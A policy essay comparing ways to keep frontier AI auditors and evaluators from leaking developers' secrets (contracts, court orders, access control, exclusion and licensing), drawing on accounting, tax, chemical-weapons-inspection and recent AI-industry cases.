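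The risk of losing his licence, senior job and pension did not deter Scott London, the KPMG partner who leaked client information to a friend. He was caught because the friend's trades left records that investigators could follow. An AI evaluator who describes a training method to a rival creates no trading records, so a disciplinary body for AI auditors would identify fewer leakers than the SEC does.

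Licensing bodies also hold secrets. In 2015 a PCAOB employee joined KPMG and brought confidential information about which of the firm's audits the board planned to inspect. Other PCAOB employees later supplied more, and KPMG used the information to revise audit files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in internal exams, but it kept its registration. A body that investigated leaks of AI secrets would often have to see those secrets, so its staff would need the same controls as the auditors.

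### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act opens companies' internal data to outsiders whom the companies did not choose. Article 40 covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who want data on the risks these services create apply to become "vetted researchers". The Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the platform is established, decides whether to approve them. For many large platforms, that country is Ireland.

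To become a vetted researcher under the EU's Digital Services Act, an applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, and disclose who is paying for the work. She must also show that she can meet the security and confidentiality requirements that fit her request, describe the measures she will take, and promise to publish her results free of charge. The status covers one project, so she cannot use it to ask for other data later.

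The coordinator then sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, but only if it lacks the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. If it asks for a change, it must propose another way to meet the request, and the coordinator decides within another 15 days. Under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025, the coordinator also chooses how the researcher gets access, which for sensitive data can mean a secure computing environment that prevents copying.

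Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the national Digital Services Coordinator ends a vetted researcher's access to a platform's data if it concludes, after its own investigation or a complaint, that the researcher no longer meets the conditions. It must first let the researcher respond. The platform can complain but cannot end the access by itself. Had a similar rule covered the outside testers of GPT-4, OpenAI would have had to take its complaint about one of them, Nathan Labenz, to a regulator, which could have treated his conversations with friends differently from his conversation with a board member.

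Article 40's sanctions are weaker than its vetting. It sets no fine for a researcher who breaks confidentiality, although she may face penalties under data protection law if personal data leaks. Once her project has ended, the coordinator can no longer withdraw her access. She has a reason to be careful if she may want the status again for another study, but not if she leaves research. The scheme also excludes people working without a research organisation, as Labenz was.

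### PwC Australia

Peter Collins led PwC Australia's work on international tax. Between 2013 and 2018 the Australian Treasury consulted him about laws to stop multinational companies from avoiding tax, and he signed three confidentiality agreements. He passed the government's plans to colleagues in Australia and abroad. PwC used this information to offer companies, including American technology firms, ways around a new law that took effect in January 2016.

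The Australian Taxation Office noticed in 2016 that several multinationals had rearranged their affairs suspiciously quickly. It then spent years obtaining documents from PwC. In 2018 it passed some information to the federal police, who did not pursue the matter, and in 2020 it referred the case to the Tax Practitioners Board, which registers tax agents. Tax secrecy law prevented the office from telling the Treasury what it had found, so the Treasury was among the last to learn that its confidential information had leaked.

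In November 2022 the board cancelled Collins's registration and barred him from reapplying for two years. It ordered PwC to train its staff and to manage conflicts of interest properly. The board relied on its rule that tax agents must act with integrity, because its confidentiality rule protects clients and the Treasury was not Collins's client. Its decision came almost seven years after the law took effect, and the public learned of it only in January 2023.

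In May 2023 a Senate committee published 144 pages of PwC emails that the board had collected. The firm's chief executive stepped down within a week, and the Treasury referred the matter to the federal police, who opened a criminal investigation but had charged nobody two years later. By late June PwC had agreed to sell its government consulting business, with more than 1,000 staff, for one Australian dollar. It also agreed not to bid for new federal work, an arrangement that lasted until mid-2025. The financial regulator later banned Collins from financial services for eight years.

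PwC lost its government work in about eight weeks, which cost it far more than anything the board had ordered. Its government customers acted because they could read the emails, which could not have been published without the slow investigation. For AI auditors, this suggests that a disciplinary body should publish its findings promptly and have the legal right to warn the other developers an auditor works for. In 2024 the Australian parliament made some of these changes. It let the tax office and the board tell the Treasury about suspected breaches, and gave the board up to 24 months to finish an investigation instead of six.

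### The chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and investigates suspected attacks. Its inspectors do not hold licences, but they have a standing duty of secrecy, and the OPCW can discipline them. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each of them to sign a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it.

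In March 2019 the OPCW published its final report on the Syrian town of Douma, where dozens of people had died in April 2018. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. Two months later a group of British academics published an internal engineering assessment by an inspector, Ian Henderson. He thought the two gas cylinders at the site had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would have pointed away from the Syrian government, since it had the aircraft. Later in 2019 WikiLeaks published emails and drafts, including a protest by another inspector, Brendan Whelan, about changes to an earlier report.

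An inquiry commissioned by director-general Fernando Arias reported in February 2020 that both men had deliberately breached confidentiality. Arias said that they had played limited parts in the investigation and could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Whelan had left in 2018 and Henderson in 2019, so he could not dismiss them. The convention lets the director-general waive an inspector's immunity after a serious breach, so that a national court can try him. But a prosecution would need a country with a suitable law and the will to use it in a dispute that divided the UN Security Council. In practice the OPCW could criticise the men publicly and refuse to employ them again.

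The inspectors argued that the organisation had suppressed evidence. Whelan objected that managers had rewritten a draft in 2018 and overstated the case for chlorine. Leaked minutes showed that toxicologists the OPCW had consulted doubted that chlorine explained the victims' symptoms. Henderson said he had tried to raise his findings internally, and that the final report contradicted what members of the team had concluded after visiting Douma. Both wanted the organisation's scientists to debate the evidence openly. The OPCW replied that it had commissioned three independent engineering analyses for the final report. In 2023 a separate OPCW team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

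The OPCW inspectors may have been wrong about Douma and still have had a fair complaint about procedure. An organisation that publishes one agreed conclusion and keeps disagreements secret leaves dissenters with little choice but to stay silent or leak. The OPCW also commissioned the inquiry into its own critics, which made it easier for their supporters to dismiss the result. An AI auditing firm could reduce both problems by letting staff attach a signed dissent to a report, subject to the same redactions, and by having an outside body handle confidentiality breaches. That body would still have little power over people who had retired or no longer wanted its approval.

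### What a lost licence costs an AI evaluator

The cost of losing a licence is the difference between what a person earns with it and what she could earn without it. Call the yearly difference *D*. If *δ* discounts future years as it did for lost audits, permanent expulsion costs

*L* = *δD* / (1 − *δ*)

Suppose an accountant earns $200,000 a year and could earn $120,000 in a job that needs no licence. *D* is then $80,000, and if *δ* is 0.8, expulsion costs her $320,000. A two-year ban like the one Collins received would cost her 0.8 × $80,000 + 0.64 × $80,000 = $115,200 if she got her old job back afterwards.

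Suppose an AI evaluator also earns $200,000 but could earn $400,000 at a developer. Her *D* is negative, so she would lose no money by being expelled. She may still care about her reputation, but the licence gives her no added financial reason not to take a developer's secrets to a competitor, which is the breach developers fear most.

US law closes part of this gap for financial auditors. Anyone barred by the PCAOB needs official permission to take an accounting or financial management job at a public company. A similar rule for AI would forbid developers to hire a struck-off evaluator for work related to what she had audited. Only a statute could impose such a ban reliably, because antitrust law discourages developers from agreeing to one voluntarily, and a rival that wanted the secrets she had learned would have no reason to join.

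### What exists for frontier AI in late 2026

Neither the United States nor the EU requires a general licence to audit frontier models. California has come closest. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors, one compulsory and one voluntary.

From January 2029, the compulsory law forbids anyone to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses controls that a system needs to comply with state law, so an evaluator who tests an unreleased model for dangerous abilities under a voluntary agreement will probably not have to register. Applicants describe their methods and pay a fee, but take no exam. The state can refer an auditor who breaks the law's rules to the attorney general. It can also remove her from the register after written notice and a chance to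 fix or contest the problem.

The enacted rules do not include a duty of confidentiality, although the 2025 draft did. The draft, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), allowed an auditor to disclose a client's confidential information only with written authorisation or under exceptions for subpoenas, official inquiries, legal defence, the sale of a practice, professional consultation and peer review. These exceptions closely followed California's rule for accountants. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) says the strict limits were meant to protect the companies under audit.

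Without that clause, a leak is not in itself grounds for removing an auditor from the registry. The agency in charge could change that, because the law allows it to adopt further standards of professional conduct. Until then, the California Board of Accountancy can discipline an accountant who leaks a developer's secrets, but an engineer who does the same faces only the remedies in her contract. The law also requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, so a developer that normally insists on the return or destruction of its documents will have to let auditors keep some records, and should specify where they are kept.

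The voluntary law creates a higher status, the independent verification organisation. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must write procedures for suspending or ending that status, and must consider conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, conduct that casts doubt on an organisation's integrity, and "lapses in cybersecurity". The last ground could cover unintended leaks caused by carelessness, which few other sanctions do. But no developer has to hire such an organisation, so losing the status would hurt only if customers, insurers or courts came to value it. Courts have some reason to, since the law makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant evidence in lawsuits over harm from AI systems.

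Newsom then ordered the state to move faster, and the registry should open in 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). He also asked for advice on placing verification organisations inside frontier developers' offices. If California made such placements compulsory, the power to suspend an organisation would start to work like the power to suspend a licence.

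Illinois requires audits but has not created a body to discipline auditors. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act gives an auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents that a developer publishes. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that the developer may, in return, restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of material, require the auditor to work on its premises, and impose confidentiality obligations. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), but the Act regulates developers, so a developer whose auditor leaked information would have to rely on a contract claim.

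Other states have hesitated to require audits at all. The memo *AI Audits* describes how California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act lost their audit requirements during drafting in 2025. A 2025 Michigan bill would have required auditors to employ or contract people with expertise in both corporate compliance and AI model safety.

The EU's AI Act has something like a licence for auditors of products other than frontier AI systems. Before some high-risk AI systems go on sale, an approved testing organisation called a notified body must assess them. Notified bodies must have procedures to keep what they learn confidential, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy. National authorities can suspend or withdraw a body's approval, and a breach of these requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

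General-purpose models such as GPT or Claude fall outside that system. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the authorities and others who help apply the Act to keep information confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article makes an exception where EU trade-secret law permits disclosure, for example to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. It sets no penalty for an expert who breaches it, so any punishment has to come from the expert's contract, employer or national law.

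The EU's code of practice relies on contracts too. *AI Audits* explains that the code asks developers to include the results of independent evaluations and security reviews in a report on each model, or to explain their absence, but does not make an audit compulsory. The code expects evaluators to have suitable security and to have agreed to protect any commercially confidential information they need. Nobody gives them a status that a regulator could withdraw.

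### Proposals for the White House Accord

The Accord requires six companies to engage outside auditors by the end of December but, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes, does not set up a government certification process. Two audit firms have publicly asked for stricter rules. Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, wants assessors' work to be independently reviewed and the missing rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest to be written. She adds that the process should be cheap enough for smaller developers to take part. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary associated with the compliance firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

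Both firms would gain from rules that suited established auditors and kept cheaper competitors out. That does not make them wrong, since customers cannot tell a careful audit from a careless one. But a standard based on their experience could favour firms skilled at checking procedures over small nonprofits that are good at finding dangerous behaviour in models.

The most detailed proposal comes from Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators. They want a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, with standards approved by a government. It could accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them, revoke their credentials and refer serious cases for enforcement. They concede that the necessary laws may take time to pass, and expect pressure from customers, investors and insurers to fill the gap until then. They also suggest that the body could settle disputes over redactions. An evaluator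 who followed its decision would have a strong defence if accused of a leak.

### Whether licensing would shrink the pool

Very few people can run the hardest tests on frontier models, and many of them hold shares in AI companies or used to work for one. A licence with exams, fees and a waiting period could drive some of them away. In a 2019 paper, Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared neighbouring areas on either side of US state borders and estimated that licensing reduces the number of people working in an occupation by 17% to 27%. The same reduction in a field of 200 qualified evaluators would be a loss of 34 to 54 people. AI evaluators differ from the barbers and electricians in such data, but they are at least as free to leave, because developers would readily hire many of them.

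A small field also makes expulsion harder to use. In 2002 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up its licences after a criminal conviction over the Enron scandal. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had collapsed, leaving large companies with four major auditors instead of five. The PCAOB did not expel KPMG over the stolen inspection plans, and PwC Australia kept its registration as a tax agent. If only a handful of organisations could audit a frontier developer, a regulator would be very reluctant to strike one off, and the auditors would know this. Disciplining individuals avoids this problem, because a firm can replace a partner.

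The business groups that opposed California's registry cited the shortage to argue against audits altogether. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) told the state Senate that the field lacked a robust framework for governing auditors' professional conduct, but it opposed a bill that would have started to build one. BSA later objected that the second bill set few objective minimum qualifications. Its members include companies that would have to pay for audits, but it was right that registration alone does not make auditors competent.

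Licensing could also enlarge the pool of auditors in one respect. Developers now tend to admit evaluators they already know, and a doctoral student has no record to reassure them. A licence from a body that checks backgrounds and punishes leaks would let a developer trust someone unfamiliar. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues would offer academic researchers extra training and let people without accreditation do limited technical work under an accredited organisation.

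Licensing requirements should depend on what an evaluator can access. Anyone with an account can query a released model, so requiring a licence for that would keep out researchers and protect almost nothing. Someone who handles weights, or who reads one developer's training methods and then audits its rival, could cause more damage than any evaluator could compensate for. Requiring individual licences only for that small group would leave most evaluators unaffected. But the scheme would fail if the licensing body took as long as Australia's did, so the body would need the power to suspend someone at once and hold a hearing within days.

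The more serious worry is who would run the licensing scheme. Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026) that Trump administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to evaluate frontier models because of their ideological leanings. Many safety evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. A government that controlled licences could exclude them without mentioning their views. An evaluator who lost a compulsory licence for political reasons could not work for any developer, whereas one who displeases a single developer can still work for its competitors. Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove board members, and would draw much of the board from outside the AI and auditing industries.

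## The mechanisms compared on the same cases

Who should have the power to shut an auditor out matters little if shutting her out would not have stopped the leak. The mechanisms are easier to compare when they face the same breaches. Five invented cases cover the main types:

- An evaluator leaves a folder of test transcripts open to anyone with the link.
- An auditor gives a newspaper evidence of a danger that the developer is hiding.
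- A foreign state recruits an auditor to copy a model's weights.
- An auditor takes a job with a rival and uses what she remembers of a training method.
- A secret known to five audit firms appears anonymously on a public forum.

The table assumes that the developer has every mechanism available, including a court-enforced undertaking, which an American developer cannot currently get for a voluntary audit.

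| Case | Court-enforced undertaking | Contract | Access control | Exclusion | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed folder | Contains a little: a judge can order known recipients to return copies | Contains, if it requires prompt notice | Prevents, if the files never leave the developer's system | Punishes, and discourages owning up | Punishes, and can require training |
| Newspaper | Punishes, and may recover some copies | Punishes, or prevents by allowing a safer disclosure | Limits the proof she can take | Punishes, but she has already accepted the loss | Punishes, after hearing her reasons |
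| State recruit | Nothing once she has left the country | Nothing | Prevents, and logs help attribute | Nothing | Background checks may prevent |
| Move to a rival | Contains, by barring her from certain work | Punishes, if the developer can prove use | Prevents only by showing her less | Nothing | Nothing, unless a law stops rivals hiring her |
| Anonymous post | Helps attribute, through searches that a judge orders | Helps attribute, if it grants inspection rights | Attributes, if logs or marked copies narrow the field | Punishes the innocent with the guilty | Helps attribute, by demanding papers from all five firms |

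### The exposed folder and the copied weights

Surge AI, an Anthropic contractor, made almost exactly the first mistake. Its open spreadsheet listed more than 120 websites workers could use in training Claude and over 50 they had to avoid, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. Anthropic said it had not known the list existed.

Securing Anthropic's own files would not have prevented this leak, because the contractor had reportedly written the document. Auditors also write notes, spreadsheets and draft reports about a developer. The developer can keep these documents in its secure environment, which gives the auditor somewhat less privacy, or it can require precautions by contract and rely on the auditor to take them.

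Exclusion can make this case worse. Suppose the evaluator finds the open folder herself, closes it, and thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone will ever learn of it. If the developer drops every auditor who admits a leak, confessing costs her the $360,000 in future profit from the earlier example, while silence costs her an expected 0.2 × $360,000 = $72,000. She keeps quiet, so the developer probably never learns that it should change the passwords in the transcripts. A promise to keep auditors who promptly report honest mistakes would help more here than any penalty.

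Penalties are also nearly useless against an auditor recruited by a state, who may expect to resettle abroad or may be acting under threat. Only access control reliably stops her, because she cannot get a full copy of the weights if they never leave an enclave or can leave only at a few megabytes a day.

The same control would do much less to protect documents. Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google engineer whom American prosecutors charged with economic espionage over the hardware and software behind the company's AI data centres. Prosecutors said he copied files to a personal account for about a year before Google noticed. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The government could try him because he lived in California, and as an employee he was under Google's supervision.

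### The newspaper

An auditor who goes to a newspaper out of conscience has usually accepted the penalty in advance, as the expert who leaked the Zyprexa documents apparently had. Access control can stop her from taking documents, but she can still describe the danger from memory. The newspaper then has a claim it cannot check and the developer can more easily deny.

A contract can remove the auditor's reason for going to the newspaper. If it lets her publish her conclusions and report a danger in confidence to a public authority, she can warn people without revealing the training method. But the developer drafts the contract, and a company that hides dangers has the most reason to refuse such a clause. Without the developer's consent, a licensing body could write the same permission into its rules for every auditor, and a statute could extend to auditors the protection that California's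 SB 53 gives employees.

If the developer is hiding a serious danger and no authority will act, a mechanism that prevents this disclosure protects the developer at the public's expense.

### The move to a rival

Courts can punish the use of a stolen secret, but the developer has to prove that the secret was stolen and used. xAI sued OpenAI over Xuechen Li, an engineer who had allegedly described xAI's training techniques in a recruiting presentation to OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in June 2026 without letting xAI amend it (Mondaq, *File First, Pay Later*, 2026). She held that xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI knew it was hearing trade secrets, and that a company does not unlawfully acquire a secret merely by receiving what a candidate volunteers. In July, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal fees.

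An evaluator who leaves to work for a client's rival could pass on a secret in an interview or over lunch. The client would have to show that the rival had sought the secret or used it.

In a suit filed against OpenAI in July 2026, Apple alleges that its former engineer Chang Liu kept a work laptop and downloaded dozens of confidential files after leaving, according to Eadicicco and Gold (2026), in *Apple accuses OpenAI of using stolen trade secrets*. The Straits Times' *‘LOL, I found out I can access the network storage’* reports that Apple also quotes messages in which Liu joked to a colleague about still being able to reach the company's storage. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. Whatever the court decides, Apple can offer the downloads and messages as evidence, whereas an auditor who only remembers a method leaves no such records.

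Barring an evaluator from certain work, as the Texas judge did in the ticketing case, avoids the problem of proof. Hurel and colleagues include "IP non-compete clauses" among their contractual controls. California, where most of the leading developers are based, voids most non-compete clauses that bind individual workers, although its courts uphold reasonable restrictions between businesses. A developer there could require an audit firm to keep an evaluator off a rival's project, but it probably could not stop her from resigning and joining the rival.

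### The anonymous post

When a secret known to five firms appears online, logs and marked copies are the developer's best means of tracing the leak, but they fail if the post paraphrases a fact. The developer could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the judge to order the website to identify the poster. Apple tried something similar after two websites published details of an unreleased audio product. In 2006 a California appeals court refused to let Apple obtain the sites' emails or unpublished sources.

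A licensing body could demand papers from all five firms without a lawsuit, and it would not have to show one firm's papers to the others or to the developer. This may be the most useful thing a licence does in any of the five cases. However, the source could equally well be an employee of the developer, and the body would have no power over that person.

A developer can exclude auditors after a leak without knowing which firm was responsible. Suppose each of five firms would lose $1.8 million in future revenue if excluded. If the developer drops one at random, the guilty firm's expected loss is 0.2 × $1.8 million = $360,000. If it drops all five, the guilty firm is certain to lose the full $1.8 million. The deterrent is somewhat smaller than that, because another firm might have leaked anyway. If each of the other four has a 5% chance of leaking, there is an 81% chance (0.95⁴) that none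 does, so leaking costs the firm about $1.5 million in expectation.

Collective exclusion could therefore deter firms surprisingly well. But the developer would lose four honest auditors, or five if the leak came from an employee. A developer could also use a leak to get rid of its harshest critic, even if she had nothing to do with it.

### What each mechanism offers

| Mechanism | Speed | Size of sanction | Reach to third parties | Neutrality of the decider | Cost | Effect on the auditor's independence |
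|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court-enforced undertaking | Same day for an urgent order, years for a final penalty | Up to prison | People who knowingly help the breach | High | High, and it needs a lawsuit or a new law | Good if a judge rules on redactions, bad if penalties are harsh and terms vague |
| Contract | Immediate termination, months or years for damages | Limited by what the auditor owns or insures | Almost none | High before a judge or arbitrator, none before that | Low to write, high to enforce | Depends on who controls publication |
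| Access control | Acts before the breach | None | Keeps outsiders out, but cannot retrieve a leak | The developer decides, except where both sides approve the code | High to build, lower for each later audit | Bad if the developer watches her work, good in a well-run enclave |
| Exclusion | Hours | The value of future access | None, unless other developers follow | None | Almost nothing | Usually the worst |
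| Licence | Months or years, unless the body can suspend at once | The extra income that the licence brings | Other clients, but not outsiders | Fairly high, if neither industry nor government controls it | High to set up, with fees that hurt small auditors most | Less dependence on developers, more on the licensing body |

The speeds in the table depend on preparation. Lilly got its return order on the day it discovered the Zyprexa leak because a judge was already overseeing the case. A developer that had prepared nothing would need days just to file. A professional body can take a long time when other agencies hold the evidence, as Australia's tax practitioners' board did.

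A sanction's size on paper is often a poor guide to its effect in practice. A contract may set damages at hundreds of millions of dollars, which no evaluator has, while losing access to the leading models could end a nonprofit's work. Losing a licence would hurt an accountant more than it would hurt an evaluator whom developers would gladly hire without one.

The mechanisms also differ in who pays and when. The developer pays for access control in advance, even if nobody would ever have leaked. It pays for litigation only after a leak, but xAI's experience shows that it can end up paying the other side's legal fees too. Exclusion loses the developer an auditor who already understood its systems, though it looks free.

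I rate exclusion worst for independence because the developer can use it without giving a reason, while a licensing body normally has to give one. Access control could be nearly as bad if developers have their own employees observe embedded evaluators at work, a measure that Reuters reports was under discussion in October. An employee who wanted to tell an evaluator about a problem would then have to do so in front of a colleague.

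### Employees and outside auditors

Casper and colleagues asked whether, without an external legal structure, developers could hold outside auditors to protective measures as well as they hold employees. Matching employees is a lower standard than the question suggests, because no court supervises a developer's staff and no professional body licenses them. Developers restrain employees mostly with money, supervision and the threat of dismissal.

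In principle, salary and equity are the biggest difference. An employee with unsold shares has a stake in the company's secrets. The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025) reports that, according to xAI's lawsuit, Li copied confidential documents on the day that roughly $7 million from selling his shares became available to him. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI, and then signed a statement that he had returned everything, which xAI says was false. If the allegations are right, the shares restrained him only until he could sell them. A rival can also compensate a recruit for any equity they forfeit, so equity protects secrets from journalists better than from competitors.

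Auditors lack this incentive by design. Brundage and colleagues say individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, since shares would give them a reason to write more favorable reports. The nearest substitute is to hold back part of a fixed fee until some time after the audit, then release it based only on whether the auditor has kept the company's information confidential.

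Daily supervision is easier to match. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, NDTV reports, so the company can watch them about as closely as its own risk staff. METR also restricts what its own staff can see and tests its security at least once a year. An auditor working from home for a small nonprofit has much less supervision than either group.

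Employees can also keep access they no longer need. Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, says that nearly a year earlier she asked the company to remove her access to an executive's email and it did not, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The threat of dismissal gives developers a much stronger hold over employees than over outside auditors. On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that a new OpenAI model revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak, and its security staff asked Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak to unlock their personal phones. The Journal reports that some of them had set their messages with an outside safety researcher to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says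 three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that a guard took his badge and walked him out, and that nobody told him what he had allegedly said or when, or put anything in writing. All three fired researchers deny being the source of the article, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI said it tolerates good-faith mistakes and had not fired them for raising concerns.

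Balesni says the investigators suspected the outside researcher of being the leaker. The researcher denies it, and METR has since hired him. OpenAI could dismiss its own staff on whatever evidence it found sufficient, but it could not make the researcher unlock his phone or get him fired. At most, it could keep him off teams working at OpenAI. This difference in power is the strongest support for the doubt that Casper and colleagues raised. But the episode does little to support giving developers the same power over auditors, because outsiders still cannot tell whether the dismissals were punishment for a leak.

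Career concerns may restrain auditors more than they restrain a developer's own engineers. An evaluator who plans to stay in the field needs several competing developers to trust her, whereas an engineer's knowledge of one company can make her more attractive to the next. This difference disappears if the evaluator wants to become an engineer.

A developer's employees and its outside auditors have fairly similar legal duties. American employees automatically owe their employer a duty of loyalty, which auditors do not owe the developer. Trade-secret law, including its criminal penalties, applies to both. Employees have also signed a contract with the developer, which an audit firm's staff often have not, but the developer can ask each of them to sign one.

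Casper and colleagues added the counterpoint that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to competitors, because rivals keep trying to recruit them. Lawsuits since then fit this. Apple says that more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI. In October 2026 OpenAI accused a former employee of taking files on an unreleased device to Apple and presenting the product to senior leaders there, as The News International's *OpenAI vs. Apple* reports. Apple replied that the evidence did not support the claim. *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026) reports that lawyers attribute the spread of such suits partly to fierce competition for engineers.

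None of these suits accuses an outside auditor, but that is only weak evidence that auditors are less likely to leak than employees. Suppose a group of developers has 5,000 employees with access to secrets and 50 outside auditors, and each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year. The developers should expect five employee leaks a year and one auditor leak every 20 years. Even if each auditor were five times as likely to leak as each employee, the chance of no auditor leak in two years would be about 60%. Developers also can't sue over leaks they don't discover.

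A better reason to think that employees are the greater risk is that they have more access. Anthropic's engineers have to know how its models are built, while the METR staff in its offices may not see the model architecture. But an auditor who works for several developers can carry secrets between them without changing jobs.

Private measures can probably enforce confidentiality on an embedded auditor almost as well as developers enforce it on their own staff. They fall well short of that for an auditor who works on her own machines, has few assets and has no plans to return. Even the level of confidentiality developers get from employees would not be enough to protect model weights, because employees leak too.

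### Whether court enforcement is strongest

Court enforcement is arguably the strongest mechanism because it carries the heaviest penalties, applies to some people who signed no agreement, and puts a judge in charge. But the claim that it would best protect a developer's secrets depends on four premises.

The court must know who broke the undertaking. Judges can help identify that person, as the forensic investigators in the ticketing case showed, but they need a suspect to search. If the leak is an anonymous post, the developer may never have enough evidence to name one.

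A court order also works only if the court can reach the person it binds. A court can reach an evaluator living in California, but usually not a spy who has gone home. A judge can restrain outsiders who knowingly help that person, but a foreign government that now holds the weights will ignore the order.

To be deterred, an auditor must fear the sanction when she decides whether to leak. An auditor moving to a rival probably does, because she has a salary and a reputation to protect. The auditor who goes to a newspaper may fear it and leak anyway, and the evaluator who left a folder open never decided to leak.

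Finally, the secret must be recoverable, or at least still worth containing. A judge can order a rival to stop using a training method, even if the rival's engineers still remember it. But the Zyprexa documents stayed online despite an injunction, and leaked weights would too.

All four premises nearly hold only when an auditor joins a rival in the same country, and even then the developer must first discover that she used the secret. Court enforcement is much weaker against the breaches that would do the most damage.

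A court's neutrality may matter more than its penalties. A judge would have had to tell Korbak what he had allegedly disclosed. Auditors who expected to be told this would have less reason to delete a sentence that might be confidential, so courts may help honest auditors more than they deter dishonest ones.

### Combinations for each level of access

Mechanisms work best together when one raises the chance of identifying a leaker and others supply the penalty. With the earlier figures, an auditor who is identified faces a 50% chance of losing a $500,000 damages claim and certain exclusion that costs her $360,000 in profit, for an expected loss of $610,000. If the chance of identification is 10%, her expected loss from leaking is $61,000. Adding a licensing body with a 50% chance of imposing the two-year ban, which would cost her $115,200, raises that expected loss by less than $6,000. Better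 logs that lift the chance of identification to 30% would instead raise it by $122,000.

Some mechanisms work against each other. Automatic exclusion undermines a duty to report mistakes. Close monitoring helps trace leaks but deters the developer's staff from speaking to the auditor. Whatever the level of access, the contract should therefore protect prompt reports of accidents, let the auditor report a serious danger to a public authority, and give her written reasons before exclusion becomes permanent.

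For black-box access, a short contract, an expiring account and the threat of exclusion are usually enough. The developer can close the account if the auditor shares it, and secrets such as a launch date soon lose their value. The main secret left to protect is any method the auditor finds for getting round the safeguards, which calls for an agreed delay before publication. For models already on sale, a safe harbour for the auditor matters more than secrecy.

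Grey-box access gives the auditor material that could train an imitation of the model. Access controls and a contract complement each other well here. The developer limits how much the auditor can extract and reviews unusual queries, while the contract requires her to delete the transcripts stored on her own machines. An outside expert can settle disputes over redactions. A court-enforced undertaking would add little unless the developer expects a rival to pay for the data.

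Confidential documents need a different combination of mechanisms, even when the auditor has no access to the model. A supervised room stops her from copying a description of a training method but not from remembering it. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing "clean teams" from company mergers, where the people who see confidential material stay out of decisions in which it could create a conflict of interest. An audit firm could assign two people to read the training documents, let them report only conclusions to their colleagues, and keep them off similar work for the developer's rivals for a year. A contract can bind the firm to this, but it probably cannot stop either reader from resigning to join a rival developer in California. A licence or a court-enforced undertaking would add most here if a statute let it restrict that move for a limited time.

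White-box access requires strong access control, because every other mechanism, even in combination, acts only after someone has the weights. The developer should check the auditor's background, then have her work in an enclave or a supervised room with a strict limit on what can leave. With those controls in place, penalties add little protection for the weights, though the auditor may still learn methods that call for the same restrictions as confidential documents. A developer that cannot provide a secure environment should give auditors less than full access until it can. Companies hiring auditors under the White House Accord can put only contract, access control and exclusion in place by 31 December, and contract should be the lowest priority of the three for protecting weights.
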